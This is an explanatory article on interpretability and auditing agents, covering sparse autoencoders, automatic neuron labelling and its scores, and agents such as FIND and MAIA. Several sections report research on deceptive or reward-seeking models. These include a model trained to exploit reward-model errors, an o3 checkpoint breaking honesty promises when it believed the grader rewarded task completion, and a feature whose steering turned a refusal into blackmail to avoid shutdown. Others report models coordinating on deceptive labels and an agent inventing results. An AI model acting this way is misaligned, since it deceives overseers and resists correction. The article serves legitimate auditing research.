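# Interpretability agents that propose and test hypotheses about model internals

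## What an interpretability agent is, and what a claim about a goal needs

Interpretability is the study of which quantities inside a neural network carry which information, and how they produce the output. An interpretability agent is a language model that does part of this work, using tools to read and change the internals of another model, called the target model. It chooses its own experiments and reports an explanation in words. An auditing agent looks for hidden or unwanted behaviours or goals in a target model, with or without access to its internals. Some of the resulting explanations make modest claims, such as that a certain unit responds to French text. Claims about what the target is trying to achieve matter most for safety and are the hardest to check, because outside a laboratory nobody knows the answer in advance.

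The work began with automatic labels for neurons. In 2023 Bills and colleagues gave a language model passages that strongly activated a neuron and had it write a short description. Language models then began to choose the experiments themselves, in FIND, a 2023 benchmark in which they describe black-box functions, and in MAIA, a 2024 agent for vision models covered in MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*. In 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* extended the idea from single units to whole models, using agents to search for behaviours and goals that researchers had planted.

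### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. The model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks contain units called neurons. Each neuron produces one number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the running state that later layers use. A neuron "fires" when its number is well away from zero.

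Early attempts to study networks one neuron at a time went badly. In the most famous case, which Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping directions, so that one neuron takes part in several unrelated concepts. On that view, researchers should look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each respond to some pattern.

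Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a way to find such directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a small one-layer model, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. An SAE rewrites an activation $x$ as a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

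Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature fires (zero or more), and $b$ is a constant. Training makes the following quantity small:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the other penalises heavy use of features, so that only a few fire on any one token. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 fired on an average token. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

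That training objective does not refer to meaning, so each feature it produces has an index number but no label. Any label is a hypothesis that somebody still has to test.

Researchers are again disputing whether SAEs are necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In a sceptical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objects to the number of neurons involved. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.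 For an agent, the dispute mostly affects whether it starts from neurons or SAE features, because the labels of both need the same tests.

### Changing an activation to test a cause

Reading activations can show that a feature fires when chocolate comes up. The experimenter has to change the feature's activation to learn whether it affects the model's behavior.

To steer a model, an experimenter adds a vector to the activation while the model runs, $x' = x + \alpha d_i$, and compares the output with and without the change. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as replacing a component's output on one prompt with its output on a different prompt, then measuring how the model's answer changes. For example, an experimenter might run a target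 on requests for chocolate cake and lemon cake, and copy one component's activation from the lemon run into the chocolate run. If the recipe no longer includes chocolate, the answer depended on something in that component's activation.

Replacing a real activation with an edited SAE reconstruction changes the chosen feature but also removes everything the SAE failed to capture. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend adding only the feature's change to the real activation, $x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$, which leaves the uncaptured part in place.

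### The agent's loop

One-shot labelling gives a language model a fixed set of examples and accepts the description it returns. An agent goes on to test hypotheses with new experiments. In the system that Haklay and colleagues built, the agent starts each round by reading the latest results, then writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them and requests the next experiments, with a reason for each. The run ends when the agent gives a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. On average, it took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls to explain one component.

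Suppose an agent starts from an unlabelled feature. It retrieves the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and nearly all of them are chocolate dessert recipes. The feature might respond to the word "chocolate", to desserts, or to chocolate as an ingredient. The agent writes a paragraph about a chocolate Labrador, a recipe for lemon tart, and a recipe for a savoury Mexican sauce that calls for dark chocolate, then reads the feature's activation on each. If the feature fires only on the sauce, only the ingredient hypothesis of the three fits the results. The agent can then test that hypothesis further, perhaps with a recipe that uses cocoa powder and never mentions chocolate. It writes its report once new tests stop giving unexpected results or the budget runs out.

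Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, required their agent to write down before each test which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it. Any refuted hypothesis goes into the context for the next attempt. With the stronger language models, the initial hypotheses usually fitted the observations. Failures came more often during testing, when the agent made incomplete plans, wrote code that crashed, or left hypotheses unresolved.

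### Four claims about chocolate

How much testing an agent needs to do depends on what it claims. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) provides a test model whose objective is known. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a separate network that imitates human judgement and scores their answers. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make all 52 errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

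Suppose the chocolate feature turns up inside this model. An agent could make any of these claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The feature fires when a recipe contains chocolate.
2. The feature makes the model put chocolate into recipes.
3. The chocolate is part of a wider pattern of odd behaviours, all of which reward models supposedly score highly.
4. The model behaves this way in order to get a high score, and it will exploit errors that it has never practised on.

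Testing a claim about when a feature fires takes only text and a readout of the feature, but the strength of the evidence depends on the text. Passages that the agent selected because the feature fired on them can hardly refute the label. Lamsiyah and colleagues count such passages as weak evidence and hard negatives as strong evidence. Hard negatives are inputs that resemble what the label describes but on which the feature should not fire, such as the Labrador. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), the agent writes twelve inputs that should activate the feature and twelve matched controls for every hypothesis. A label can also be too broad, so that the feature does not fire on some of the text the label covers. Templeton and colleagues found this failure harder to measure.

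Even a feature with a perfect label may do nothing on a given prompt. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), two features that both look like "green" features fire when the target answers a question about the colour of grass. They have similar activating passages and similar associated output words. Suppressing one changes the answer from green to red. Suppressing the other doesn't change that answer, but it does change the answer when the question asks for green's hex code. A label can also omit an effect. Shone and Dunlap show a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about who wrote one of the Gospels and a question about a program for cracking passwords (John the Ripper). The neuron's automatic label, which covers only when it activates, doesn't refer to that name.

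So the agent would have to suppress the chocolate feature while the target writes an omelette recipe, and check whether the target still adds chocolate. It might well do so. Anthropic's researchers found that features about reward-model biases were active alongside the cooking features during recipe writing. Switching the bias features on and off showed that they made the model add chocolate. An agent that stopped after correctly labelling the chocolate feature could miss these bias features.

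A successful intervention may not show how the model normally produces its answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which the patched direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally dormant. Patching used the first part's signal to activate the second, so the answer changed through a route the model had not been using. A null result is also inconclusive, because a model with two routes to the same answer can lose one without any visible effect.

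**What pattern it belongs to.** A pattern is a fact about behaviour over many prompts, so the agent has to move from examining the feature to counting how often a behaviour occurs. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that samples 30 responses to each prompt and flags unexpected behaviours. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing prompts and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. This agent does not touch the model's internals.

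Grouping the 52 behaviours is a separate difficulty, because they have nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models score them highly. An agent that knew only about the omelettes might reasonably report that the model likes chocolate. That explanation predicts chocolate in gift suggestions and short stories too, whereas the reward-model explanation predicts chocolate only in recipes, and also predicts habits unrelated to food. Only a test outside recipes can distinguish the two. Anthropic's auditing agents sometimes run such tests. In one published example, an agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that its target recommended bottled water too often, and then checked it.

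A claim about a goal needs evidence that an objective, rather than a set of memorised habits, explains the model's behaviour. A model that had memorised 47 habits would look the same, on those 47, as a model that was seeking a high score, but the two would behave differently on new cases. Anthropic's researchers had therefore kept five errors out of the exploitation training, and they introduced more at test time. The model exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which memorised habits do not explain. This is good evidence for the objective, but it depended on the researchers knowing which cases were new. An agent that studies an unfamiliar model, with no record of its training, also has to work out which cases are new.

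### Knowing about reward and pursuing it

These steps are still needed when the feature itself is about reward, since a model may represent reward only because the topic appears in its training text. Templeton and colleagues gave the same warning about deception features, which a model can have without deceiving anyone. Karvonen and colleagues point out that investigators often take their readings after the action is over. A reading taken then may show that the model represents having just deceived somebody, but it doesn't establish that deception was the model's goal.

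Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* show that features can look similar but affect behavior differently. Researchers tested several features related to desperation on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a scenario where the model could avoid shutdown by blackmailing someone. Strengthening one feature turned a refusal into blackmail. The others had no such effect, though at least one had similar activating passages and associated words. Based on the later features that each fed into, the researchers interpreted this similar feature as related to describing a willingness to act, and the effective one as related to acting on it.

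*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The definition requires both because a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all. The paper cites a monitor that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. This shows that the model represented its grader. The evidence for Claude Fable 5 goes further. Steering against the grader representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is evidence that the representation influenced what the model did.

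In their own test, they change a model's belief and observe its behaviour. They train two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how AI models behave, because a model could otherwise imitate the behaviour it had read about. They include the leadership's preferences because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please the users. Giving the grader and the leadership opposing preferences rules out that explanation.

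Højmark and colleagues compared copies of a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. The copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time, while the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke the promise 9% of the time. At an earlier checkpoint the gap was much smaller, 40% against 24%. They had first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party, and on short Python tasks it identified the right party each time.

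That test is about as direct as current tests of an objective get, but it covers only the kinds of task on which the researchers ran it. It also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification, because the two behave alike while the grader is watching. The second model has no reason to keep pleasing the grader once the grader can no longer affect that other goal.

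## Automatic labelling of neurons and features

A labelling pipeline takes a neuron or feature identified only by an index number and produces a short description and a score. The basic method has changed little since 2023. A program runs the target model over a large body of text and records where the unit fires. A language model called the explainer reads some of those passages and writes the label. Another model, the scorer, then uses the label to try to predict the activations, which it cannot see. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual size of an SAE as 16,384 to 262,144 features. People cannot check that many labels, so the score is often the only test a label gets.

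### Choosing the passages

An explainer can be misled if it is given only the passages on which a feature fires most strongly. Suppose the chocolate feature fires most strongly on cake recipes and more weakly on the savoury sauce. An explainer given only the cake recipes will write "chocolate cake recipes", which fits those passages but is too narrow for the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who checked labels by hand in a project for the SPAR research programme, report that the weaker activations make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the strongest ones.

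Newer pipelines therefore sample across the whole range of activation strengths. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall et al., 2026) sorts documents into bins by how strongly they activate the feature, with an extra bin for documents that don't activate it. The explainer gets ten short snippets from across the bins, with brackets around every token whose activation exceeds 10% of the feature's maximum, and must describe the feature in 20 words or fewer. *Group-SAE* (2024) used ten activating passages and ten random ones, each 32 tokens long. Non-activating passages give the explainer some idea of what the feature doesn't respond to, though random passages seldom closely resemble the activating ones.

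### Simulating a neuron

The original score comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 label neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes three steps. First, GPT-4 reads passages along with a neuron's activations and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to simulate how the neuron would fire. Finally, the researchers compare the simulated activations with the real ones.

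The usual measure of agreement is a correlation. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$ and $s_t$ is the simulated one, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar s$, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predicted and true activations have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Correlation ignores scale, so a simulator that predicts every activation at half its true size still scores 1.

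*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), AI Singapore's repost of OpenAI's account, reports that the vast majority of early explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than those written by humans. Cammarata, who started the project, later put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the team's most generous measure. Using larger explainer models and changing the target model's activation function both raised the scores. Scores also rose when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and revised the explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them, which is a small version of what agents now do.

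A low score was hard to interpret. The label might be wrong, the simulator might be bad at applying a correct label, or the neuron might not have a short description.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) instead ask the scorer yes-or-no questions. Their two tests, detection and fuzzing, are part of Delphi, a library from the research group EleutherAI. Parkhamchuk and Payne call Delphi the current standard.

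In detection, the scorer reads the label and a mix of passages, and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, the passages contain marked tokens, and the scorer decides whether the right tokens are marked. The scorer sees five shuffled examples at a time, any number of which may be correct. One example in the prompt uses a label about the tight end, a position in American football. A passage with the words "tight end" marked fits the label, while a passage about line coaches with "about" and "men" marked does not.

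The two tests reveal different mistakes. If a feature fires only on the word "chocolate" within dessert recipes, the label "dessert recipes" might score well on detection but poorly on fuzzing. Kim and colleagues read this combination as a sign that the explainer identified the context but not the tokens. They also compute an embedding score, which needs no scorer, by converting the label and the passages into vectors and checking whether the label lies closer to the activating passages than to the others.

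*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports detection and fuzzing scores as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The paper attributes most of the variance in label scores to choices in how the pipeline is built, so a label that scores 0.85 in one pipeline may be no better than one that scores 0.80 in another.

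Researchers also use scores to choose which features to keep. Dugan and colleagues want a detector of AI-written text whose reasons an auditor can read, so they discard features with poor labels. Their scorer guesses which strength bin each of 50 documents came from, and the score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true bins. When they kept only features scoring above 0.7, the F1 (a measure combining precision and recall) of the detector built on SAEs tuned to the task stayed the same, at 92.2 on one test set. The detector built on off-the-shelf SAEs fell from 88.9 to 80.9, so some of the discarded features were evidently useful for detection.

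### A perfect score for the wrong label

Suppose the feature fires only on chocolate in recipes and the explainer has labelled it "chocolate". A detection test uses 20 activating passages and 20 random ones. All 20 recipes mention chocolate, so the scorer accepts them. None of the random passages mentions it, so the scorer rejects them all:

$$\frac{20+20}{40} = 100\%$$

Now replace the random passages with 20 hard negatives about chocolate outside recipes, such as the Labrador, a factory tour and a birthday present. The scorer, going by the label, wrongly accepts 18 of them and rejects two in which chocolate comes up only in passing:

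$$\frac{20+2}{40} = 55\%$$

The label and the feature are unchanged. The random test could not have distinguished this label from the more exact "chocolate in recipes", which would also have scored 100%.

Adding more random passages would hardly help. If one passage in a thousand mentions chocolate outside a recipe, a set of 20 contains such a passage about 2% of the time. A set of 1,000 would contain about one, and the scorer's mistake on it would lower accuracy on the negatives by only 0.1 percentage points.

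On ordinary text, the label "chocolate" would nearly always give the right answer, so the 55% does not estimate its accuracy there. The figure matters for understanding what the feature represents, because all 18 mistakes point to the condition missing from the label. But writing hard negatives requires a rival hypothesis, in this case that the feature depends on the recipe as well as the chocolate. An agent that writes its own test passages can form such a hypothesis, which a fixed pipeline does not do.

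*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats a label as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to some concept. Precision, the share of texts covered by the label on which the neuron activates, measures the "all" part, and recall, the share of activating texts that the label covers, measures the "only" part. In the hard-negative test, the label "chocolate" has perfect recall but a precision of 53% (20 of 38).

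The paper also tests labels as causal claims, by checking whether the neuron mediates the concept's effect on the model's behaviour. It applies both tests to GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect. These were first-generation labels for a model whose neurons were mostly hard to describe, so current labels may not fail to the same degree.

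### Labels for what a feature does

The pipeline described so far covers only the input that activates a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues contrast this with output-oriented descriptions, which predict what a feature contributes to the text the model generates. They cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues for this second kind of description.

One way to get such a description is to multiply the feature's direction $d_i$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final internal state into a score for each possible next token:

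$$\ell_i = W_U\, d_i$$

The largest entries of $\ell_i$ correspond to the tokens that the feature promotes most, and the explainer can write a label from that list. The calculation covers only the feature's direct effect, but later layers may use the feature in other ways. An experimenter may therefore prefer to steer the model with the feature and give the explainer the outputs with and without steering.

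Labels that describe a feature's effect on the output also need a different test. Parkhamchuk and Payne found a feature whose role was to predict a next token related to applications. A human expert's label described this role and scored 55% on detection. Delphi's label described the inputs, missed the role, and scored 85.5%. Detection measures only how well a label predicts when the feature fires, so the human's label got no credit for describing the effect correctly. A fairer test would give the scorer the label and ask it to predict which tokens become more likely under steering.

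### The labels that failed a manual check

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared Delphi's labels with human-written ones for the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the Delphi labels. To pass, a label had to cover most of the feature's activations, fit in one or two short sentences, hold for edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed.

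- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described inputs for a feature that the researchers judged to be about the output.
- Two were wrong. One feature fired on tokens ending in "u", and its label was about short substrings.
- Three were unclear or too long. One spent 89 words listing weekdays and times, where the human needed 14 to say that the feature fires on times in formal announcements of events.

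Not counting the three that were only hard to read, 16 of the 50 labels (32%) were misleading or incomplete about the feature. With so few features, the result is compatible with a failure rate from about a quarter to a half. The standard was also strict, since a label that predicts activations well can fail for omitting the output. But that omission can be the most serious of the four for an agent looking for the cause of a behaviour.

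The scores reflected these failures poorly. On 27 features, labels from experts who could write their own prompts and steer the model averaged 58.0% on detection, while Delphi's averaged 85.1%. One expert wrote that a feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and this label scored 59%. Delphi's label mentioned only the phrase "so far" and scored 97.5%.

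The researchers think the scorer had trouble following the qualifications. The embedding scores, which involve no scorer, are consistent with this, since the experts and Delphi scored similarly on them, at 85.9% and 87.5%. But some of the expert labels may also have been worse. The experts wrote their labels to meet the researchers' criteria, so meeting those criteria isn't independent evidence that the labels were better.

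### Good scores for untrained networks

Heap and colleagues, whose work Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, compared label scores for features from trained models with scores for features from randomised models, which have learned nothing. The aggregate scores were similar in several of the settings they tested. If the scores measured what a model had learned, features from the randomised models should have scored badly.

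A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that fires on one word, and a label naming that word will be accurate. An accurate label therefore doesn't show that training gave the model a concept, or that the model uses it. Researchers can run the same pipeline on a randomised copy of the target model and compare the scores. If the copy keeps most of the original score, the average score is weak evidence about what the model learned, although a particular label may still be correct.

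A label can also be accurate without being specific to its feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe McCann's test for descriptive collision, in which one explanation also fits unrelated features. "Words in recipes" might score well for the chocolate feature and just as well for features about lemon, oven temperatures and weights. The remedy is to score each label against other features too, and to distrust it if it predicts them equally well. Otherwise, an agent that searches the labels for "recipes" would get many hits and couldn't tell which of them matters.

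### Sorting bad labels from bad features

When a label scores low, either the explainer or the SAE may be at fault. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool, to help people decide which. They used 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b. For each feature, they collected 20 activating passages, five from each quarter of the range of activation strengths. They also collected three labels per feature, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and gave each label fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

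Since nobody knows the right label, the tool treats agreement among the three explainers as a sign of reliability and uses the scores as a second check in case all three share a bias. Relying on models throughout could lead to deliberate deception as well as mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite work by Lermen and colleagues in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels.

Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting features into five categories. A classifier trained on their decisions then sorted the rest.

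| Category | What it means | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels capture the shared pattern | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The activating passages have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a word ending | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
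| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

Each expert decided only 85 to 106 features by hand, so nearly all of these counts come from the classifier. To check them, one of the researchers who built the tool labelled 233 features, consulting rationales from Claude Opus 4.8. Against this reference, the experts' own decisions had a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the categories, with 1 as perfect) of 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's had 0.23 to 0.29. The split between missed syntax and missed context is therefore close to worthless, as the disagreement between the experts also suggests. The finding that noisy features are the main problem looks safer, because the experts' own decisions also support it, with 61 for noisy activation and 20 for either kind of omission.

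Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the features by the scores alone. This caught only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and passed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts' sessions caught 67% to 87%. Part of the gap may be due to a lenient cut-off, since a label could pass with an average score of 0.35 even though chance is 0.5. But the experts also made little use of the scores. One ignored them, another said they hardly affected any decision, and the third looked at them but changed no judgements.

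Incoherent splitting, where the boundary between features is arbitrary, was rare, but testing labels one at a time cannot detect it. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had a separate feature. Both labels were accurate, and an expert noticed the arbitrary boundary only by reading them side by side.

The 38% study had no category for features without a pattern, so it could not have reached DECODE's main finding, though Parkhamchuk and Payne also came to suspect the SAE. An agent can run more experiments to find a missing context or word ending, but if the feature has no pattern, the agent should report that the feature has no label.

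### Neurons as units to label

If the SAE causes many of the bad labels, it may be better to label neurons instead. Neurons looked like a hopeless alternative in 2023. OpenAI's figure was 1.7%, and Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 when a human rated its interpretability. But from his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

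Neurons in current models can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones. A neuron with a negative activation subtracts its vector from the running state. A pipeline that collects only the highest activations would miss the negative ones, so each sign, or pole, of a neuron's activation needs its own passages and label.

Cammarata also explains why some neurons seem to mix unrelated things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An explainer given only the finished neuron might report two unrelated patterns, or only one of them.

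In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison was with random text, so this figure has the same weakness as the 100% for "chocolate".

Two of their other tests are more informative. In the first, they replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Unlike correlation, this measures whether the description captures the part of the neuron's behaviour that the model depends on. In the second, they used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that is too broad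 could still pass this test, since one good example is enough.

Their results also suggest that a neuron's label can leave out most of its weak activity. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert blocks raised its loss, the error in its predictions, by only 2.9%. The noisy lower activations that caused problems for Parkhamchuk and Payne may therefore matter less for neurons. But an average over ordinary text could hide a rare behaviour that depends on weak activations, and behaviour driven by a hidden goal might well be rare.

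A label should describe a neuron's output as well as its inputs, because a description of inputs alone can omit a lot, as the "John" neuron showed. The output is comparatively easy to interpret, since Shone and Dunlap found that the vector a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by their activating passages, automatic descriptions and outputs. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is useful evidence about the labels because it doesn't depend on a language model's rating of them.

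For an agent working on an unfamiliar model, neurons are now a reasonable place to start. Using them requires no extra training, and even a neuron that seems to have no pattern is part of the model being studied. The drawback, as inneratom-ai objected, is that larger models need many more neurons on each token. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An agent that has correctly labelled one of these neurons will usually have found only part of the mechanism.

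## Agents that test hypotheses about a single neuron or feature

A one-shot labeller can use only the passages it receives, which may fit more than one label. If a feature fires only on the word "can't", for example, its activating passages fit both "can't" and "negative contractions". *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a feature in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, labelled it as responding to contractions with "n't". The paper's agent wrote test sentences containing "won't" and "don't", found that the feature did not fire on either word, and narrowed the label to "can't".

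An agent that chooses its own inputs can also fail in new ways. It may never try an input that activates the unit, or it may write only tests that its leading hypothesis would pass.

### Functions with known descriptions

Nobody knows the true description of a real neuron, so it is hard to measure how often an agent is right. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. An agent could run a function on any input and see the output, but could not read the code. Most of the functions worked on numbers or strings. In the rest, a language model simulated a neuron or a larger module. Some of these scored how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, and others applied a rule, such as mapping a country to its capital, sometimes with an exception for one continent.

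One hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 began with six everyday words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. It then tried other vehicles, and "bus" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, "train" 0.13, and "boat" and "airplane" almost nothing. After one more batch, GPT-4 reported that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles. That is close, but the low score for "train" already counted against it, since trains travel on the ground but not on roads.

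GPT-4 did worse on a numeric function that falls from 9.7 to 0.7 as its input passes 5.7. It tested every whole number from −50 to 50, and the outputs included 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7. The experiment was a good one, but GPT-4 misread the results and reported that the fall happened between −6 and 0.

The GPT-4 agent failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions. A judge model scored each written description by picking which of three examples it fitted, so guessing would score 0.33. The agent scored 0.56 on hidden concepts. GPT-4 scored 0.89 when it ran no experiments and instead received ten fixed words, two of them related to the concept. Its score was still 0.89 when it could also experiment after seeing those words. Experiments helped more with rules such as country to capital, where the score was 0.74 with fixed examples alone and 0.92 with both.

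The agent therefore struggled with concepts mostly because it had trouble finding relevant words to test. It tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. An agent studying a real neuron can avoid this problem by starting from the passages that activate the neuron most. Those passages are less useful for finding exceptions, and GPT-4 sometimes missed small regions where a function behaved differently. Misbehavior that a model shows only in rare circumstances would be hard to find for the same reason.

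Llama-2, a weaker model, often invented a function's outputs instead of running the function. This is an early case of confabulation, in which an agent reports a specific finding that its evidence does not support.

### MAIA and a neuron for bowties

MAIA, the agent in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* by Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), studies neurons in vision models. It consists of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, and a library of tools. For each experiment, it writes a short Python program and then reads the activations and images that come back. With a neuron that responds to bowties, a run might go like this:

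1. MAIA retrieves the 15 images that activate the neuron most from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The tool highlights the part of each image that caused the activation.
2. It writes several hypotheses, perhaps that the neuron responds to bowties, to formal clothing, or to necks.
3. It has an image generator draw a bowtie on a pet and another on a child. If the neuron fires on both, formal clothing becomes a less likely explanation.
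4. It has an editing model replace the bowtie with a plain shirt. If the activation drops, the bowtie was probably responsible, provided that the edit changed nothing else.
5. It revises the list and runs more experiments until it is confident, then writes a description and a short label.

The editing model sometimes fails, so MAIA's instructions are to request replacements and never removals. Successful edits can produce images that few photograph collections would contain, such as a horse with antelope horns.

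Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA label 100 neurons in each of three vision models. They compared its labels with those from MILAN, an older captioning model that sees only a fixed set of images, and with those from human experts, who used MAIA's tools to label a quarter of the neurons. For every label, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven neutral ones. A second copy of GPT-4 then chose, from all of the neuron's prompts, the seven that matched each label best and the seven that matched it worst. If a label is good, the best matches should produce images that activate the neuron strongly. MAIA beat MILAN on all three models and often did as well as the experts. But the neutral images for a label like "intricate masks" were things like a red bus, so the test has the same weakness as a detection test with random passages.

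The researchers also built 85 synthetic neurons from an image-segmentation system, so that they knew what each one responded to. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges chose which of two labels was closer to the true description. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the experts' in 53%. The comparison with experts covers only about 21 neurons, so it is best read as a tie. Both percentages measure which label the judges preferred, not how often MAIA's labels were correct.

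Another of the paper's experiments gives better evidence, because no language model scored the result. The researchers took an image classifier trained on computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background. The classifier had partly learned the backgrounds, so its accuracy was only 73.1% when the pairings changed. MAIA tested 50 of the classifier's neurons and kept the 22 it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier built on those 22 neurons reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 75.7% for one built on 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method.

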